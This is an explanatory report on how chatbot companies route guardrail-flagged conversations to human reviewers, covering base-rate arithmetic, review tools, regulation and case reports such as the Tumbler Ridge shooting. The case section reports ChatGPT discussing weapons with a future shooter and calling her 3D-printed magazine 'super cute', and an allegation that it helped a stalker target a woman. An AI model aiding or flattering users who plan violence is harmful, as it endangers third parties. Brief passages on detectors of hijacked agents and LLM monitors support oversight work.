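# Human review of flagged AI outputs and the use of reviewers' decisions in evaluation sets

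## How a flagged turn reaches a human reviewer

Companies that offer chatbots and other services built on language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) write policies on what users may ask for and what the model may produce. No company can have people read every conversation, so companies use automatic checks, called guardrails, to screen turns against the policy. A turn is one user message or one model reply. A guardrail is usually a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a second language model, and it flags turns or conversations that may break the policy. Human reviewers then read some of the flagged material and decide whether it does break the policy.

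Human review of flagged AI outputs grew out of content moderation on social networks, and much of its tooling and statistics still comes from there. It raises the questions of whether people can review flags well and in time, and whether an organisation can use their decisions to measure how good its guardrail is. A company that pays for review also collects many human judgments, and it may be tempted to use them as a free test of the guardrail.

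### One turn, step by step

Suppose a user writes a message that reads like a threat against a colleague. The guardrail returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system flags any turn that scores above it.

There is more than one sensible way to choose the threshold for flagging. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of guardrails at the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) based it on the share of ordinary traffic they were willing to flag. They set it so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers moderation systems where a language model decides first, instead weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a reviewer's time. Either way, a lower threshold catches more violations but gives reviewers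 more to read, so the choice is partly a staffing decision.

Checks can also run in sequence. In one version of the Anthropic system, a classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a slower, more accurate one. Only the second classifier could block a reply, so a false alarm from the first used some extra compute but did not disturb the user. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

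Rules then determine what happens to the flagged turn. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open-source safety software, describes this step in *Automated Routing & Enforcement*, a chapter of the manual for its free review tool, Coop. Coop compares each new item with every active enforcement rule, and all the rules that match take effect, so a single post can trigger several automatic actions. One possible action is to send the item to a human reviewer. Coop then works down an ordered list of routing rules and sends the item to the queue named in the first rule that matches, or to a default queue if none does. If a message matches both a spam rule and a threat rule, the higher rule determines its queue, so careless ordering can put a threat in the spam queue.

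Some flags never reach a person. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), after a classifier flags a turn, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Staff may separately investigate patterns of violations across an account and warn the user or close the account.

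If the possible threat goes to a queue, a reviewer opens it. In Coop, the oldest job comes up first. According to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, the screen shows the flagged item, the account behind it, other content from the same user, and the text of the policy. The reviewer can ignore the item, move it to another queue, or take any action the organisation has set up, such as a warning or a ban. According to ROOST's release announcement, *Meet Coop V.0*, reviewers also see each queue's priority and how it is doing against its service level, a target for how quickly reviewers get to flags (for example, 95% within one hour).

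OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes much the same route for ChatGPT. Trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They decide that it breaks the policy or points to possible violence, send it on for more detailed review, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. The context may show that a message that looks harmless alone belongs to a worrying series, or that the threat against the colleague is dialogue from a short story. Disputed or uncertain decisions often go to an adjudicator, a more senior reviewer who settles them.

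Last, the system stores the outcome. ROOST's *Coop User Guide* describes a log that staff can download, showing the decision on each job and who made it. If the user appeals, a different moderator looks at the case and may overturn the decision.

### Acting on a case and labelling it

The stored decision determines what happens to the user or the conversation. It can also serve as a label, meaning an answer that the organisation treats as correct when it tests or retrains the guardrail. A decision that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for the other, which is easy to overlook because a single click records the decision for both.

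Escalating a flagged turn and labeling it for an evaluation set differ most clearly in how soon a decision is needed. If the threat is real, somebody should look at it soon, so a reviewer who is 70% sure has good reason to escalate at once. A label that is 70% likely to be right is a poor thing to test a guardrail against, but it can wait a week while a second and third person read the conversation and an adjudicator settles their differences. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether model replies to distressed users were desirable. One reviewer's verdict on a borderline turn is therefore weak evidence of the right label.

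Review software tends to be built more for acting on flagged items than for checking reviewers' decisions. Coop never gives the same job to two moderators, which makes sense for clearing a queue, but it means nobody can measure how often two moderators would have agreed. ROOST listed quality checks on reviewers' decisions and expert-labelled test sets as work for after the first release.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a gold set, a separate collection of examples with expert-checked labels, which the image-sharing platform uses to grade both its human reviewers and its language models. The gold set is small because expert labels cost more than everyday decisions, which are plentiful but less trustworthy. Pinterest also ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, since a policy change can make a previously correct decision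 wrong. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, during the development of OpenAI's moderation classifier, vague instructions led annotators to rely on their own judgment and label inconsistently. The team therefore held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

Even a careful reviewer's action may not show whether the flagged turn broke a rule. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that when a platform reverses a removal on appeal, the original decision was not necessarily wrong. The user may have supplied new evidence, the policy may have changed, or the platform may have restored the post out of goodwill or because of an action it took on the whole account. First decisions can be just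 as hard to interpret. A reviewer might ban a user over a pattern across ten conversations, even though the turn that was flagged broke no rule. If someone then copies "banned" into a test set as that turn's label, the guardrail's flag will be wrongly counted as correct. "Ignore" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the turn was harmless or that the violation was too minor to act on.

### Why most flags are false

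An invented service makes the arithmetic concrete. It handles 10,000,000 turns a day, and 1,000 of them violate the policy. Its guardrail sorts a day's turns like this:

| | Violating turns | Harmless turns | All turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates describe the table.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all turns that truly break the policy: 1,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.01%.
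- **Recall** is the share of violating turns that the guardrail flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless turns that the guardrail wrongly flags: 9,999 of 9,999,000, or 0.1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged turns that truly break the policy: 800 of about 10,800, or 7.4%.

So the guardrail is right about 99.9% of harmless turns and most violating ones, and yet more than twelve of every thirteen flags are false. The reason is the size of the two groups. Harmless turns outnumber violating ones by about 10,000 to 1, and a tenth of a percent of an enormous group is still far more than 80% of a tiny one. In general,

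precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

Improving recall would hardly raise precision, which would reach only 9.1% if the guardrail caught all 1,000 violations with the same false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 13.8%. For half the flags to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 12,500. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, because a guardrail that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of all turns correctly, a better score than this one gets.

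The flags are still useful. Reviewers find 800 violations in the day's 10,800 flagged turns, but would find about one in the same number of turns picked at random.

The invented figures are close to real ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs of distress need not break any rule, but a safety system still has to find them among ordinary messages. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an earlier sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. When violations are this rare, the false positive rate is nearly the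 same as the share of all traffic that gets flagged, and Cunningham and colleagues tuned their classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats.

Psychologists call the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of other models, applies the idea to detectors that seem accurate but raise many false alarms because the event they look for is rare. The benchmark's assumed rate of bad cases was 8%, 800 times the rate in the invented service. Even at that rate, no model tested caught at least 75% of the bad cases with a precision of 70% or more.

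*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with about the same ratio of false to true alerts as the invented guardrail. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, and an attacker can hijack one by slipping it instructions. The detector ranked runs well, scoring a random attacked run higher than a random clean one about 88% of the time. But with attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. That prevalence is 200 times the one in the invented example, so the invented guardrail needs a false positive rate about 200 times lower to reach the same ratio.

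The detector's precision also depended on the type of clean runs. It was 11.7% when they were all clearly benign and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be confusing. A chatbot's guardrail probably has the same weakness, so its false positive rate could rise on a day when many people ask about a shooting in the news, even if nobody has changed the guardrail.

### Before the output, after it, and without a flag

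Reviewing an output before it appears, or an agent's action before it happens, can prevent harm, but somebody has to wait for the review. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, so the guardrail usually acts alone. Agents leave more room for human review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, checks each command before the agent runs it. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is in the middle of a job and has no training as a reviewer.

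Review after a response is sent doesn't delay the user. It can't undo what the user has already read, but it can limit what happens next. The ChatGPT route, with its bans and appeals, mostly works this way. Later review can also serve only for learning. For example, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade each one for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

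For routine quality rating, the organisation samples chats whether or not anything flagged them, and people or an LLM judge (a language model working from a written rubric) grade them. This isn't urgent, because there is no case to act on. Pinterest does something close to this with posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content: ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample of what users saw. Scores from the company's enforcement models make risky posts more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate corrects for those unequal chances. The scores never serve as labels, which come from a language model that the team checked against the majority vote of three people. False positives are a problem for this kind of measurement too. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest,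 about half of the violations it reports are not violations.

Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide nearly every item on platforms unless the law requires a person to do so, and that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide. Measuring takes a lot of work when violations are rare. The invented guardrail misses 200 violations a day, and none of them enters the flag queue, so reviewers cannot calculate its recall from the flags alone. A rater who drew turns at random would read an average of 50,000 to find each missed violation.

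## What companies and laws say about review and its time limits

Outsiders can seldom observe a company's reviewers at work, so most public information comes from companies' own accounts and legal requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both describe how they check flagged conversations or accounts. Such documents are good evidence of policy and intent but weak evidence of practice, because a company can describe a careful review process without publishing how long cases take or how often reviewers are right.

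| Route | What triggers it | Who reviews | What they may do | Time promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, possible rule-breaking | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, hash matching | Trained staff | Dismiss, escalate, close accounts | None for the review |
| ChatGPT, danger to others | Signs that a user plans to harm someone | A small team, with deeper investigation of serious cases | Close accounts, notify police | None |
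| ChatGPT, teenager in distress | Signs of possible self-harm | A small, specially trained team | Alert a parent with a linked account | None in the April 2026 statement |
| ChatGPT, Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | A small, specially trained team | Alert a person the user has chosen | Under one hour, as an aim |
| Claude, enforcement | Detection and monitoring by Anthropic's Safeguards team | Human share not published | Warn, suspend or close accounts | None |
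| Claude, appeals | A form from the banned user | Safeguards team | Restore the account | "As soon as we can" |

### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI's April 2026 statement is the fullest of these documents. Reviewers have limited access to user data and work inside secure systems under confidentiality rules. When they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. "Immediately" applies only once OpenAI has reached its decision, so it doesn't limit how long a flag can wait for review.

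Staff then investigate a limited subset of cases in more depth and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. The statement does not list the criteria, so nobody outside the company can check whether staff followed them in a known case.

OpenAI has changed its description of when it calls the police. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that conversations in which users plan to harm others go through specialised pipelines to a small team, and that the company "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. In its 2026 statement, OpenAI instead commits to notifying police of an imminent and credible risk to others. It also calls the referral criteria flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. The shooting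 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, happened between the two statements, in February 2026. OpenAI afterwards acknowledged that it had not reported the suspect's troubling messages, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

Flexible criteria let reviewers act on a vague but real threat. But with such criteria, two reviewers can more easily disagree about the same conversation, and it is harder to say afterwards that not calling the police was a mistake.

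OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and the 2026 statement mentions police only for danger to others. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a small team that reviews signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm and contacts the parents if it finds acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations. They get only the information they need to support the teenager, by email, text message or push notification.

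The 2025 statement also reports that the automatic checks let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. If a classifier that feeds a review queue makes the same mistake, reviewers never see the case, however fast they work.

### The one-hour aim

Of these statements, only OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure for speed. The optional feature lets an adult user name another adult, such as a friend or relative, who has one week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them directly. Reviewers then look at the situation. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without details of the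 chat.

A person reviews every notification before it goes out, and OpenAI writes that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour." This is looser than a service level, which would specify the percentage of notifications to be reviewed within that time. A team that left half its cases until morning could still say that it strives for an hour. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the hour begins when the user sends the message, when the monitoring system flags it or when the case enters a queue. Those moments may be seconds apart, or much further apart if the system needs several messages to recognise a pattern.

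Having a person review each flag before an alert goes out helps when most flags are false, because a contact who had received several false alarms might stop taking them seriously. However, the review delays the alert in every real crisis. ChatGPT's own message to the user does not depend on the reviewers, so it partly makes up for this delay, but it also tells users flagged by mistake that a friend may be alerted.

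The aim applies only to people who have enrolled and whose contact has accepted. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 statements give no comparable figure for reviewing threats against other people, although those are the cases that may lead to a call to the police.

### Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes more numbers. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic counted 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

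Not all of those bans were decisions about flagged conversations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds, including opening an account from an unsupported location. In August 2025, Anthropic's description of the count mentioned only the usage policy. In January 2026, it added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The large increase in bans came later, so the new wording does not explain it.

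People probably did not review most of these cases before the ban. The total for early 2026 comes to about 63,000 bans a day, and reading them at five minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours of work a day. Anthropic does not publish how many of the decisions a person made or checked.

Bans are reviewed again when users appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the appeals. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 out of 36,000, or 4.2%. These counts can't show whether the error rate rose, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the company made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of all bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million.

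The true figure is probably between those two, though the counts don't guarantee it. Someone who runs hundreds of throwaway accounts for spam has little reason to appeal, which would make people who appeal more likely to be innocent than the average banned user. But some innocent people give up or sign up to a different chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that not every reversal corrects a mistake.

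Anthropic breaks down its child-safety figures more clearly by kind of detection. In the same half-year it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, led to 12,614 of them. A classifier for previously unknown images led to 2,018, and 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming or imminent risk to a child. So for about five in six reports, somebody had already made the main judgment when they first identified the image. Grooming has to be recognised from a conversation, which is much closer to reviewing flagged turns.

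### Deadlines in hours

Legislators have set firm deadlines mainly for material that users post where others can see it. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, if the person it shows did not consent to its publication and makes a valid request. The law mainly covers platforms that offer a forum for users' own content, so a private exchange with a chatbot would usually fall outside it, but a shared gallery where users publish the images they generate might be covered. The 48 hours start when the platform receives the victim's request, not when a guardrail flags the image.

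Canada may adopt a shorter limit. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in Parliament in June 2026, would give social media services 24 hours to act on a user's flag about intimate images shared without consent or content that sexually victimises a child. Within that time, the operator would have to either dismiss the flag, for instance because it is frivolous or repeats an earlier one, or make the content inaccessible in Canada. The person who posted the content and the person who flagged it could then present their arguments. The operator would make its full decision after that, "as soon as feasible" or within a period set by regulation, and either person could ask for a reconsideration.

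This procedure separates a quick, reversible action from a slower judgment about whether the content broke the rule. An organisation that wanted to reuse such decisions as labels would do better to use the later judgment. The 24-hour limit would not apply to chatbots. The bill would require chatbot operators to let users flag harmful replies and to confirm receipt of each flag, but it sets no deadline for anyone to read the flags.

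### European rules

The European Union's main law on online content, the Digital Services Act, mostly requires "timely" and "diligent" action instead of setting deadlines in hours, as the North American rules do. Online platforms above a certain size must let users complain about moderation decisions and may not settle those complaints by automated means alone. A company that hosts users' content must also promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

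The act also requires covered services to publish some of the information that company statements leave out. Their transparency reports must include the median time taken to act on notices of illegal content, indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and, for platforms, the median time taken to decide complaints. A median gives little information about the slowest cases, which matter most when someone is in danger, but it measures what services did rather than what they aim to do.

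The act covers chatbots only in part. It regulates services that carry, store or publish other people's information, and it is unclear whether a one-to-one conversation with a model counts. Anthropic treats certain features of Claude.ai as covered and reports on those. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both Anthropic's own detection and reports from users. It also describes how Anthropic and its outside search provider block web addresses that lead to illegal or policy-violating content. Such figures may therefore be of little use for estimating how long a flagged private chat waits for a reviewer.

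The EU AI Act's provision titled "human oversight" has limited relevance to review queues because it covers high-risk systems and sets no deadline for reading flagged conversations. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design those systems so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a general chatbot is not classed as high-risk merely for being a chatbot.

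### Adam's Law in California

California has come closer than the EU to regulating the alerts themselves. Its governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and the main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The law applies to companion chatbots. An earlier statute, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and some other narrow tools, but a general assistant that people confide in could well qualify.

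The committee's analysis describes the bill as it stood in June. That version would have required the operator to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm covered by the bill. The final text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, replaces the 12-hour deadline with "as soon as practicable" and requires notice only when the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

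Even then, the operator can either notify the parent or give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with a crisis helpline. The California State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, *A Victory for Children*, mentions provisions "requiring notice to a parent" in the event of a credible threat, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. But once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can and has not already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

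A twelve-hour deadline is easy for a court or an auditor to check, but twelve hours is a long time in a suicidal crisis, and some companies would treat the limit as permission to take that long. A deadline of "as soon as practicable" could mean minutes for a large company with staff on duty at night. But it also invites argument about what was practicable, and a company with too few reviewers might cite its own backlog as the reason for a delay.

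The law does not require a person to make the decision. A classifier could trigger the helpline option on its own, without a review queue. Notifying a parent is harder to automate, because the operator must not do so if the message would risk serious harm to the child. Software that detects signs of suicidal thinking may miss that the teenager is afraid of the parent who would get the alert, while a reviewer who reads the whole conversation is more likely to notice.

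Outside auditors will check compliance from 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditors must report whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describe how the operator tested its safeguards. A separate California law will produce public figures sooner. From July 2027, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These figures will show how often the automatic response was triggered, but not whether a reviewer read any of the conversations.

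### Canada and reports to the police

Canada's bill has separate duties for chatbots. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately. It would also have to direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a human being. These duties do not require a person at the company to read the flag, and there would hardly be time for a review before the interruption.

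Canada's Bill C-34 would require each chatbot operator to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would set out the criteria, "if any", the operator uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. It would also give the number of notifications, the forces notified and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances. The bill does not oblige companies to report threats to the police, but according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP.

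In *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper likewise reads this part of the bill as a duty to publish policies and statistics, not to report incidents. Penalties for violations could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator could therefore penalize a company for filing no plan, but a company that filed an honest plan with a very high threshold for calling the police might still comply with this part of the law.

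Privacy is the main argument for stopping short of a reporting duty. A few months before the bill appeared, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, argued against using an earlier online harms bill, which had lapsed in 2025, for this purpose. That bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Geist argues that a chatbot conversation has no audience, so it resembles a private message far more than a public post. To find dangerous users, a company would have to analyse prompts and patterns across private exchanges, which is the kind of monitoring lawmakers had deliberately excluded.

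The objection has force, but companies such as OpenAI already scan conversations for signs of violence, so a reporting duty would change what they do with the results rather than introduce monitoring. If a company faced penalties for missing a threat but none for a needless report, it would have good reason to lower its threshold and send doubtful cases to the police. When violations are rare, most of those extra reports would concern people who were writing fiction, venting or asking about the news. Careful human review limits that harm but is harder to do under a short deadline.

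Bill C-34 still involves some monitoring, because a chatbot can interrupt a user who expresses suicidal intent only if an automatic check examines what users write. The government says that services would not have to look proactively for all harmful content, and the bill excludes private messaging.

The bill's details may still change. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) reported in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that the bill was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026 and that the committee planned to take up amendments in the new year. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to state expressly that safety plans must deal with content moderation processes, among other things. When the government introduced the bill in June, officials told reporters that passing it could take a year and setting up the regulator another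 18 months. On that timetable, the first police-notification figures under the law would not appear before about the end of 2028.

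## Case reports of late, disputed and successful reviews

Until regulators publish such figures, most of what outsiders know about particular reviews comes from journalists, court files and people who test the products. A review can go wrong because the guardrail misses the conversation, the flag waits too long, people misjudge it, or they respond badly after deciding. The public cases include problems at each stage, though outsiders often can't tell at which stage a problem occurred.

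### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations and sent them to human reviewers. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for involving the police. The company's leaders decided not to report it. OpenAI banned the account, and a spokeswoman later said that a referral would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others."

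The teenager then used a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on material from the chat history and on unnamed people who knew of it. It describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms, which continued until February 2026, and others about homemade explosives, methods of suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. In autumn 2025 she uploaded a photo of a 35-round magazine she had 3D-printed, and ChatGPT called it "super cute."

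On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

The public learned of the earlier ban from the press later that month. OpenAI then acknowledged the second account in an open letter to the Canadian government, and said it had found that account only after the shooter's name was known. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026), the company also told the government that it would have reported the first account under its revised referral rules, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort."

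Judgement is the obvious candidate for the stage that failed, but that depends on what counts as a wrong judgement. The attack came eight months after the review, and few people would call a threat that far off imminent. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have applied their rule correctly and still made a decision with terrible consequences. In that case, changing the rule was more important than training the reviewers. OpenAI did not publish the June conversations after the shooting, so outsiders can't easily judge how credible the threat looked at the time.

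The ban that followed the decision was a clearer failure, because it closed only one account and the user continued for months on another. A question about whether a magazine feeds properly could come from any hobby shooter, but it is more concerning from someone recently banned for describing gun violence. A reviewer would have known about the ban only if a person or software had linked the two accounts. It is unclear whether the guardrail flagged any of the later conversations.

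It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it, so they may already have known about the danger, and a report may have added little. But they may not have known that she was describing shootings to a chatbot, and OpenAI's staff presumably didn't know about the guns.

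Families of the victims have sued OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts 37 lawsuits in California over the shooting. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 new ones were filed around the start of September.

The plaintiffs in the September suits say that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who recommended a report judged the case well, and a team with other concerns overruled them. In that case, training reviewers would not fix the problem, and "not referred" would be a misleading label for the conversation.

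### The Florida stalking case

A case from Palm Beach County, Florida, had a much better outcome. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. Over about two months, he described how he would wait for her with a gun, kidnap her and kill himself afterwards. OpenAI reported him to the FBI through an emergency disclosure. The FBI passed the tip and two months of chat history to the county sheriff's office six days before his arrest, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* dates the arrest to May 29.

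Those six days matter for judging the report because the deputies also looked at evidence beyond the chats. They checked on the woman and learned that he had kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him. She had saved screenshots of threatening messages, and detectives matched details in them to the ChatGPT records. One deputy concluded that the chats showed "rehearsal and planning" and were more than emotional outbursts, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. The deputy had the man's messages but not the chatbot's replies.

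The man flagged by ChatGPT pleaded guilty on August 13 to three felonies: written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. Citing court records, Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports a sentence of eight years' probation, including two years with a GPS ankle monitor. The judge withheld adjudication, a Florida procedure that allows a sentence without a formal conviction, though people sometimes describe the case as a conviction.

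Detection, judgement and the action after the decision all worked here, but the waiting time is harder to assess. The man wrote in one message that he would kill the woman by the end of the month. If he wrote that in March, as the press accounts suggest, his deadline had passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office heard about him, and she was lucky that he hadn't acted on it. The public record doesn't explain the delay. The guardrail may have missed the early messages, the flag may have sat in a queue, reviewers may have watched for a pattern before acting, or the FBI may have held the tip for a while. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

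The defence lawyer said that the man was not violent and owned no firearms, although he had told ChatGPT that he owned some. Nobody can say whether he would have attacked her. But he was already stalking her, so the report was worth making even if he never meant to carry out the plan. This makes it harder to score referrals as right or wrong by whether the user would have killed someone.

OpenAI has made at least one other such report. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a man in Brazil who told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities, and they arrested him.

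Another stalking case, so far only an allegation, concerns the decision to restore an account. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* covers a lawsuit in which a woman identified as Doe alleges that OpenAI restored her stalker's full access to his paid plan although his messages made his mental state obvious. She also says that ChatGPT had produced a report that targeted her by name. If a court agrees, at least part of the fault would lie in restoring the account, which usually gets less attention than the ban.

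### The reported backlog at OpenAI

A long gap between a threat and a report may occur because nobody has opened the flag yet. In autumn 2026, the British news outlets the Observer and Tortoise published an investigation in which a former OpenAI investigator described a months-long backlog and a team without round-the-clock cover. By this account, a planned school attack came up for review only after its intended date.

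The claim is serious, but it comes from one former insider, and OpenAI publishes no waiting times that would confirm or refute it. OpenAI could meet its one-hour aim while another queue grew for months, because that aim covers only alerts to a user's trusted contact.

If the account is accurate, the system failed because the conversation waited too long for review. The guardrail had flagged it, and a reviewer who read it after the date could still have judged it correctly. That judgement would be a good label for testing the guardrail. Anyone who measured the system only by whether reviewers' decisions were correct would count the case as a success.

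A lack of out-of-hours cover and a backlog need different fixes. If a team works only weekday office hours, a threat sent at six on Friday evening will go unread until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, even if the team clears its queue every day. A small weekend rota could solve this, but it would do little about a backlog of months, where review order matters more. Tools that serve the oldest job first, as ROOST's Coop does within each queue, would put a threat to act next Friday behind months of older flags unless a routing rule sent it to a separate queue.

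### A test of parental alerts

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents who link their accounts. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested the product's review route from outside the company. Its Youth AI Safety Institute published the results in October and rated the product an "unacceptable risk."

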